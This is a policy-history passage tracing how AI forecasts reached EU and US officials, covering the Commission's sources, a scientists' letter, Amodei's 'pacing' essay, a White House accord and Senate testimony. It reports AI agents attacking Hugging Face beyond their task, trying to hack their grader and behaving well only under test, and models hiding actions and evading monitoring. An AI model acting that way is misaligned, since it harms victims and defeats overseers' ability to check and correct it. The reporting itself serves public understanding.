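The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request for documents, as it told Veale in reply to an unrelated request. It can take another 15, for a total of about six weeks, if it has to consult several departments, as it did in AsktheEU's *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines* (2025). The ICCL waited about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The delay could have been ordinary slowness, or officials could have had no file on the sentence and needed time to put one together.

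L'Indipendente reported that the Commission replied that it had relied on its departments' professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. The Commission named Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Three of the four are company heads, which is unusual for a literature review. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission had provided quotations as well as sources.

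Neither report gives the titles of what the Commission quoted, or distinguishes essays from blog posts and interviews. Amodei's two earlier essays both allowed for powerful AI in 2026, so either could support "next year". Altman's op-ed gives no date, so if the Commission quoted him on timing, it used something else. Huang usually makes his predictions on stage or in interviews. We can therefore say that the Commission named Amodei as a source, but not that it cited "Machines of Loving Grace" or any other essay.

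That November, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT. The group objected that the Commission had not disclosed this and said that chatbots can give wrong answers. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had its own GPT tool and that "there is always human oversight", but did not explain the link.

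The link is also relevant to where the forecast came from, but it does not settle the question. An official may have asked ChatGPT for supporting statements after the ICCL's request arrived, in which case the linked material may have had nothing to do with the speech. But a speechwriter could equally have used ChatGPT in the spring and kept the link.

The reply has an advantage over an interview or a hearing because it did not depend on von der Leyen volunteering anything. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, endorsed Huang in his own speech about machines surpassing human intelligence, so his audience could see at least one person he listened to. Von der Leyen named nobody, and without the request, outsiders could only have guessed at her sources from the similarity of the dates.

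But the Commission wrote the reply months after the speech, for a critic, and had good reason to choose impressive names. The people it cited to defend the sentence may not be the ones the speechwriter relied on. An email from before 20 May in which a policy officer sent the speechwriter a quotation from Amodei would be much better evidence. If the line began in Paris, the most useful emails would be from January or February. EU law lets institutions withhold internal papers if releasing them would seriously undermine their decision-making, so such emails might never become public.

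The list also does not show that von der Leyen had read anything by the four people on it. Her staff may have found the date she repeated. Vice President Vance, by contrast, said he had read what was almost certainly "AI 2027", but he did not repeat its dates.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the sentence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later there were more than 200 (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* described signatories in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology. They also wanted the Commission to check companies' claims about AI carefully and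 to seek impartial scientific evidence.

The letter's opening paragraphs, which a Czech blog reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), describe the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories argued that the Commission was damaging its scientific credibility by repeating them, and that baseless hype was feeding a speculative bubble. Their most practical worry was about the Commission's staff, who both regulate AI companies and buy from them. Officials who trust a supplier's forecasts will find it harder to judge whether its products are worth the price. Shrishak and Birhane put the cost of the Commission's generative AI project at about €7 million over three years. The project runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.

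Those opening paragraphs name Amodei, Huang and Altman but leave out Bengio, the only person on the Commission's list who does not run a company that profits from AI. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar omission. It criticised von der Leyen for repeating in September 2023 the words of an open letter about AI risk, which it attributed to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They had signed the letter, but so had Bengio and many other academics, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had published it. The critics had a good case that von der Leyen listened too much to companies, but they weakened it by ignoring the scientists who shared some of the companies' expectations.

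A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The date has held up better than the letter. By September 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, which is hard to reconcile with the signatories' view that talk of AI nearing human reasoning was baseless. Their criticism of the method was stronger, because listing four well-known names is not an analysis, and the Commission could have assembled a similar list for a bad forecast just as easily.

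The Commission neither withdrew the sentence nor defended its date. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. Planning had to stay flexible, the spokesperson added, and not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. This is a fair summary of von der Leyen's argument about the budget, though not of the words "we expect this to happen". By then the sentence existed in several versions:

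| Who | What the forecast had become |
|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | Some people expect models to approach human reasoning within a year |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | "We expect" AI to approach human reasoning next year |
| MLex, November 2025 | She claimed that AI would reach human-level reasoning by next year |
| Combs, November 2025 | She made a statement about superintelligence |
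| Commission spokesperson, November 2025 | No prediction of human-level AI next year |

The spokesperson denied a claim close to MLex's version, but von der Leyen had said "approach", not "reach". Someone who saw only Combs's headline might think von der Leyen had forecast superintelligence for 2026, earlier than even "AI 2027" predicted.

### Whether any decision rested on the sentence

Kris Shrishak, the ICCL fellow who co-wrote the article with Birhane, told RTÉ that by promoting hype the Commission risked "proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds". The obvious place to look for such effects is the EU's long-term budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed spending €2 trillion over 2028–2034, and in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* von der Leyen described the plan as "more flexible". But she already had a reason to want flexibility, because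 officials could not move 90% of the budget, and floods and heatwaves supported her argument as well as AI did. Her case for the proposal would have been just as strong without the AI sentence in her May speech.

The timing also counts against a link. The new budget would start in 2028, at least a year after the date she had given for AI. If she had planned around that date, she would probably have asked for money sooner.

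At least one specialist news service led with a different part of the speech. Agence Europe's *Competitiveness Fund should be guided by joint investments* began with the president's promise that Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, would remain separate from a new fund for industry.

The Paris speech in February is a better candidate, because von der Leyen used the summit to announce a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would provide €50 billion and companies and investors the rest. The May sentence came too late to have caused this. The more cautious February version may have helped win support for the plan, but officials must have been working on it before she spoke. She also presented it as a way to compete, saying that the AI race was "far from over" and global leadership "still up for grabs". Large data centres tend to take more than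 a year to build, so few could have been ready by the date she mentioned.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that forecasts of this kind had entered EU policy anyway. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, published in April 2025, which describes the next generation of leading models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan is better evidence than the budget speech that the idea of AGI had reached an official programme, but the quoted passage gives no date for AGI. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but an official could support that without expecting AGI, because demand for ordinary AI might keep growing. The same is true of the Commission's later Apply AI strategy, which encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic or policy decisions.

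## The September 2026 calls to slow AI and the White House response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by leading companies broke into real computer systems without permission. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which tests AI systems, published an investigation in late August. By the end of September, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed slowing AI down, and President Trump had signed a safety accord with AI companies.

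### The July letter and Coxon's thread

Employees of AI companies had been asking for something similar since July, in the petition that had encouraged Kokotajlo. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 of them wanted the US government to be able to "pace" automated AI research. An official who talked about "pacing" AI that autumn could have picked up the word from the employees, weeks before Amodei used it in a title.

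Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in a social media thread that tens of millions of people saw. He warned that AI development was accelerating dangerously. The thread was better suited than the essays to reaching officials because it was short enough to read between meetings and Coxon had just given up a job at one of the companies he was criticising. Given the size of the audience, some officials or their aides almost certainly saw it, but that does not show that it influenced them.

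### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay four days later, on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that two things had convinced him, although the timing suggests a reply to Coxon. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed members for the group and tried to hack the system grading its work.

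Nobody was hurt in the attack and it did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Officials can use this forecast more easily than his earlier ones because it concerns a familiar kind of harm and does not depend on a definition of AGI. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents, and that all of them should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been their own.

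His plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
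2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step depends partly on governments, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. The evaluators matter to both kinds of agreement, because no company will slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating.

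Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from their failures. He believed that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

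Puel (2026) published a French version the same day in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* and asked whether Amodei had changed his doctrine. In January Amodei had thought an agreement to slow AI was hopeless, but he now wanted governments to try for one. His view of what should happen if they failed had hardly changed.

### If China does not slow down

Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down, but only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quoted him as saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead". If American companies slowed more than that, the Chinese projects would overtake them. The Chinese projects would then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they got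 through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Without falling behind, American companies could gain only as much time for safety work as their lead over Chinese companies. Suppose they are four months ahead and the Chinese keep going at full speed. If the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese catch up after eight months. The Americans will have made four months' progress in that time, which gives them four extra months for safety work. Slowing by a different amount would change when the lead runs out, but not the total gain. In July Amodei had said that distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, a lead too short to provide the year or two he wanted.

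Companies could get more time only if the lead grew or China slowed down too, so Amodei's essay asked for both. To lengthen the lead, he repeated his earlier requests on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, and called for better security at the AI companies. For American officials who wanted to slow AI, the essay made export controls part of the same policy. It presented Chinese officials with both an offer to cooperate and a plan to keep China behind.

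The calculation may also be too pessimistic. If Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models, they will slow down when there is less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued in late October that America's real advantage was having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, more chips mean more automated researchers, more experiments at once and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. On this view, America could let China narrow the gap between their best models and still be much stronger. The argument depends on China not getting many more chips, so it also makes export controls more important.

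Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not just stop while China continued, but wanted Amodei to explain which kind of lead mattered, since a country could have the best model but fewer drones, factories or trained engineers. Bauschard also noticed that Amodei feared AI could escape human control, yet assumed that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. Amodei could answer that he had mentioned both dangers, since he thought the Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, but the military danger still requires a system that does what the Chinese government wants.

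It was also unclear whether China would accept a deal. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), pointed out that Amodei wanted to negotiate with a government he had called a "grave danger". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept permanent second place. He wanted Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Shultz reported that Amodei, in a CBS interview after the essay came out, was confident of only one narrow agreement, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

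In this passage, Amodei also wrote that he agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent had evidently expressed that view first, though a reader who later found the same warning in one of his speeches might attribute it to Amodei's influence.

### The first responses from officials

Amodei's competitors Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay within days, and Shultz thought it had also started a conversation with another competitor, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Officials were divided over the essay.

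Trump seemed unmoved by the case for slowing down. In the week after the essay appeared, he posted repeatedly on Truth Social, his social network, about who would win in AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, welcomed the posts and argued that his instincts on technology were often right. The posts are evidence that the subject had reached the president, but not that he had read the essay. They also show that he was little reassured by Amodei's promise that America would never slow down enough to lose its lead over China, since he still talked about AI as a contest to be won quickly.

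David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to go ahead and slow down on their own. His response did not address what Amodei had asked the government to do. A company can slow itself down, but it cannot safely make a pact with its competitors to do the same or force them to let evaluators in. Sacks later called the alarm a political ploy. Like his earlier charge of regulatory capture, this was an accusation about motives, and even if true, it would not explain away the Hugging Face attack.

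In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sponsored a bill. Members and their aides usually spend weeks on a bill's text, so Coxon's viral thread, posted only a few days earlier, may have had very little influence on it. The thread could more easily have affected when the sponsors announced the bill, or how much attention they got, than what they wrote.

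### Who should set the pace

Several critics agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not want AI companies to decide how fast to develop AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition could make the risks worse, but saw it as a reason for public regulation. He wrote that technologies develop in the directions that make money, and that regulation changes which directions those are. In his view, letting the companies set the pace would mean trusting the people whose incentives had caused the problem.

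Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A speed limit could protect the leader from being overtaken, but it would also restrict the leader most, at least at first, because companies further behind could keep catching up. Which effect was larger would depend on whether the rule limited how capable any model could be, which would hurt Anthropic, or how fast each company could improve, which would keep the competitors in their current order.

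The objection applies most strongly to promises that a company can withdraw. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators, so he was not proposing pure self-regulation. But companies would still help design the standards, and would know far more about their own models than the officials approving them. Shultz liked the idea of evaluators but expected companies to obstruct them. He thought Congress should require companies to give evaluators access, but probably wouldn't.

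Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wanted to take the decision away from governments as well. She proposed a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity and independent of both the labs and national governments. The assembly would have no financial or electoral interest in the decision. But it would have no power over data centres unless a government granted it, and in September 2026 the governments that mattered most were competing with each other.

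### The accord and the executive order

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump hosted AI industry executives at the White House. The guests included Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

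The accord has four layers of oversight and includes internal and external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg said it was important to build public confidence that the technology worked as intended. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

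Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance had almost certainly read "AI 2027" the year before. The administration's approach was close to what Sacks had told the companies, except that the government had now endorsed their promises. Karpf had warned against this arrangement two weeks earlier.

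Trump signed a separate executive order the same day as the accord, and press reports sometimes confused the two. The order was mostly about a name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said it would replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that federal agencies were to use the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

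The order makes official language a much worse guide to what officials believe. Before it, a federal memo that mentioned superintelligence was probably about AI far better than people at nearly everything, and its author had probably met the idea in an essay, a briefing or a conversation with someone who took it seriously. From October 2026, the same word could refer to a program that sorts benefit claims. Uses of "super intelligence" in government documents would rise sharply that autumn, but the increase would show only that agencies had followed instructions.

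None of the essays had asked for a new name. The table sets Amodei's September requests beside what the administration had done by November.

| What Amodei asked for | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| Require evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company | Signed a voluntary accord with internal and external audits; Amodei said it "advocated similar steps" |
| Support limits on the rate of AI progress | No known limit; Amodei was still asking for one in November |
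| Seek coordination with authoritarian governments | Took steps towards an incident hotline with China |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the following weekend, after his meeting with the company leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the force, which would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent would also be members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

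Clayton's superintelligence force was a committee that would ask people for their views, while the government project Aschenbrenner described was meant to build AGI. Someone who had read Aschenbrenner might still see the beginnings of his project in a superintelligence body run by the head of American intelligence. The resemblance is mostly in the name, which followed from the executive order.

The task force's stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Amodei also wanted America to stay ahead, but so that it could develop AI more slowly. Nothing in Trump's stated aim suggests that he had accepted that reason. The choice of Clayton, an intelligence director, to lead the task force suggests that the president may have been worried about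 cyberattacks and foreign spies, since an intelligence director would be an odd choice to lead a policy on jobs or schools. Officials could have got both worries from the summer's incidents, the essays or their own agencies.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

The day after the White House meeting, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had written to the administration with Elizabeth Warren in 2025 about chip controls. Kokotajlo published his spoken remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

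Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. His forecast covered research work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, but not other jobs such as nursing or plumbing. He thought automating research was the step to watch because he expected superintelligence to follow from it.

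He used the summer's attack, which involved about a thousand agents, to explain what could go wrong. A company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and its human staff would be like a board of directors, relying on the AI to tell them what was happening. The agents in the attack had known they were going beyond their task, despite some safety training. They had also done reasonably well on tests of their behaviour, so the tests had given false comfort.

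Kokotajlo thought such problems would become harder to notice:

- Models increasingly know when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about what they will do elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are getting better at hacking than people are, and might use that skill to hide what they have done.

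He recommended that the government make the industry far more open, because METR had investigated only one of several incidents and had spent only six days at OpenAI. He also recommended that it move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their compute for research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He said the rest could go to safety work and useful products, and prices might fall.

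The second proposal is more concrete than anything in Amodei's plan, and an official could check it by counting chips. But a fixed share would slow research less as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute tripled every year, 10% of it would equal 50% of today's total after about a year and a half. To keep research slow for longer, the government would have to lower the share again or limit the amount of compute used for research. Kokotajlo offered a test that avoids this problem. He said that if companies were really pacing themselves, progress towards automated research would visibly slow. He told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development but had not yet meaningfully done so.

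Hawley seems to have been more interested in liability for harm caused by AI. Darren Chua, who watched the hearing and commented on Kokotajlo's post, recalled the chairman stressing liability and Kokotajlo replying that it was necessary but not enough. Courts may impose penalties years after the harm, while the reward for reaching AGI first is immediate.

In these remarks, Kokotajlo described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and did not mention "AI 2027" or China. Like Pottinger and Beall, he may have left out what he thought would distract the committee. His 2028 estimate is the clearest case of senators hearing a short timeline directly from someone who wrote a famous scenario, but his testimony does not show that any senator believed it.

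### October to December

In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He again rejected a pause as impossible and undesirable. By asking for a law so soon after voluntary promises were signed at the White House, he implied that those promises were not enough, which was much of what Karpf had said.

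He applauded the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The administration had announced them in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. This was the closest any government had come to Amodei's third step, but it was much less than he wanted, since two countries can tell each other about accidents without either slowing down. As of early December, Congress had passed no law limiting the speed of AI development.

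### What moved officials

The incidents explain the White House response better than the September texts do. Its measures would help catch a misbehaving model or tell another country about it. The administration did not take up the texts' most distinctive request, which was to slow AI down. An official who had read about the Hugging Face attack but had never heard of Coxon or Amodei might well have asked for audits and a hotline.

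The texts also depended on the incidents. The attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing, and Kokotajlo returned to the summer's incidents four times in a five-minute talk. After years of asking officials to trust a forecast, both men could point to something that had already happened. The effect of the texts is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because an official who was persuaded by the essay may have been persuaded by the attack it described.

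But the incidents do not easily explain the timing. METR's investigation had been public for about a month when the executives came to the White House. The accord followed Coxon's thread by three weeks and Amodei's essay by 17 days. The thread and the essay could plausibly have turned a technical story into one the president had to address. The accord's outside audits also resemble the evaluators in Amodei's plan, which suggests that his essay had an influence, although people had proposed audits of AI companies long before, and Amodei had an interest in describing the accord as similar to his plan.

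The essay may also have influenced policy by changing what Amodei's competitors would sign, even if no official read it. A voluntary accord was easier to reach once Altman and Musk had agreed in public that AI should slow down. Amodei also attended the meeting, so he could have made his case to Trump in person.

Knowing when the White House first invited the executives would help to decide between these explanations. If the invitation went out before 8 September, neither Coxon's thread nor Amodei's essay can have prompted the meeting, though either could still have changed what the companies agreed to there.

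## How the texts reached staff and agencies

"Situational Awareness" takes most of a working day to read, and congressional aides who cover AI usually cover several other subjects too. They are more likely to learn its argument from a briefing, a game, a six-page memo or a colleague than to read the essay, and they may not be told who wrote it.

### Briefings

ControlAI (2026), which campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence, reported in March 2026 that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It said it had reached over 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country. These counts are the group's own and don't show who attended or whether anyone changed their mind.

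The results are easier to see in Britain, where about three of ControlAI's staff worked on Parliament, starting with no contacts there. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two House of Lords debates followed. In March 2026 MPs from several parties tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that the Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Such bills rarely become law. Some MPs had therefore adopted ControlAI's argument, though they may not have read any of the famous texts.

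The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, promoted "AI 2027" to policymakers on the day it came out. Its *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) called the scenario the kind of insight that everyone should absorb. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the group, so the recommendation was not independent.

AI companies also brief officials. In one week in April 2026, OpenAI held several briefings for Senate and House committees and another for the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what that meant for national security. Staff who attend Anthropic's briefings can hear much of Amodei's case without reading his essays.

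Officials may hear only one side in a private briefing. But at the April 2026 roundtable where Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might end in destruction, the panel included Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he said, according to the report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. He also wanted the government to fund safety research.

### Tabletop exercises

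The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has run more than 30 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis around a conference table. Its *About Us* page lists congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the players. Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players.

The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when AI is already better than people at coding and a stolen copy of it is in China. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler described playing the AI. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to decide the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Most games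 end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, and sometimes China invades Taiwan.

The authors start the game in April 2027 because they consider it the last point in their story that is anything like a robust prediction. Players therefore spend the afternoon assuming the short timeline was right. They may come away with better ideas about what a government should do, but the game gives them no new evidence about when such AI will arrive.

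RAND, a think tank that does a lot of work for the government, runs a shorter game called "Day After AGI". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, described four runs of one version in 2025. Ten to 16 players act as the heads of departments on the National Security Council, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They have two hours and two turns:

1. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players discuss what to recommend to the president.
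2. A week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. They have to advise the president again.

Players found their advice depended on who was responsible for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter a move on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so many wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks. They also said the government had no adequate plan for shutting down compromised systems.

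RAND invited people from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. But only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND had also sought out people who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the players' views are a poor guide to what a typical official thinks.

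Another version of the game was closer to the essays' arguments about a race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported six runs, also under the title *Infinite Potential*, in which players learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing, so the game could strengthen either view.

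The exercises have continued to spread. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported ten runs of a RAND game about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. RAND also ran games in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK's AI Security Institute and a Canadian research institute, each for 15 to 20 senior officials (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In July 2026, members of two House committees and their staff played a war game about a Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

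Players can mistake a game designer's assumption for a finding. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players included former government officials. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That may be true, but the players had no evidence for it beyond the moderator's statement.

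### Fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. It has more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* advertisement. Past placements include the Defense Department and RAND, according to *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* in the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

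Readers of the texts can become officials' colleagues. The "AI 2027" website recommends the Horizon Fellowship and a fellowship at RAND to people who want to get involved. Someone could read the scenario in April, apply that summer and, a year or so later, be drafting questions for a senator who has not heard of "AI 2027".

There is no public evidence that a fellow showed an official one of these texts. Horizon was placing fellows before any of the texts came out, so a fellow who expected AGI soon could already have brought that view to Congress.

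### Think-tank papers

Think tanks turn forecasts into the kind of document that officials are used to reading. RAND's Jim Mitre did this with AGI in testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers "in the next few years". His five problems were:

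- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an overwhelming first cyberattack
- a gradual shift in the balance of power
- help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons
- AI that acts independently of people
- instability caused by the race itself

Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" had covered most of these, but Mitre asked senators for contingency plans, not for belief in a particular date. An official can support such plans while thinking AGI unlikely. In June he gave a talk on the same subject to a Pentagon programme that brings outside experts to military planners. He compared AGI to "a team of geniuses working in tandem", according to a summary from NSI (2025). The phrase sounds like Amodei's "country of geniuses", though the summary does not credit him.

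The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president. It stated that "the next level of AGI" was expected that year, and cited in a footnote a blog post by Sam Altman and an article by SCSP's own president, Ylli Bajraktari. The memo describes AGI as arriving in stages, so "the next level" need not mean AI that matches people at most work. A hurried reader could easily miss this and tell a superior that SCSP expected AGI in 2025.

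The memo called for several "Manhattan-styled programs", including an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general. It also called for the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries used as weapons against the United States. The memo is the clearest case of a company leader's forecast appearing in a document written for the president, but it does not show that the president or his staff read it.

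SCSP was already interested in competition with China before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness". *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out that SCSP had published its own strategy a month earlier, in May 2024. The writer thought Aschenbrenner's essay was probably influential, but that mainstream policy discussion was already moving in the same direction.

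Some think-tank researchers saw "AI 2027" before the public did. It thanks Matt Chessen, who co-wrote two of the RAND reports; Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS); and Samuel Hammond, a witness at the September 2025 House hearing. Commenting on a draft does not imply agreement, since the list also includes the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus. But when one of these people later discusses AGI with an official, it is hard to count them as a source independent of the scenario.

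By August 2026, researchers no longer had to justify studying AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examined how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. A year earlier, a CNAS researcher had argued against focusing so heavily on AGI in The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which praised the White House's AI Action Plan for never using the term. The plan was the administration's main AI strategy and followed months of memos and briefings about AGI.

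### "Superintelligence Strategy"

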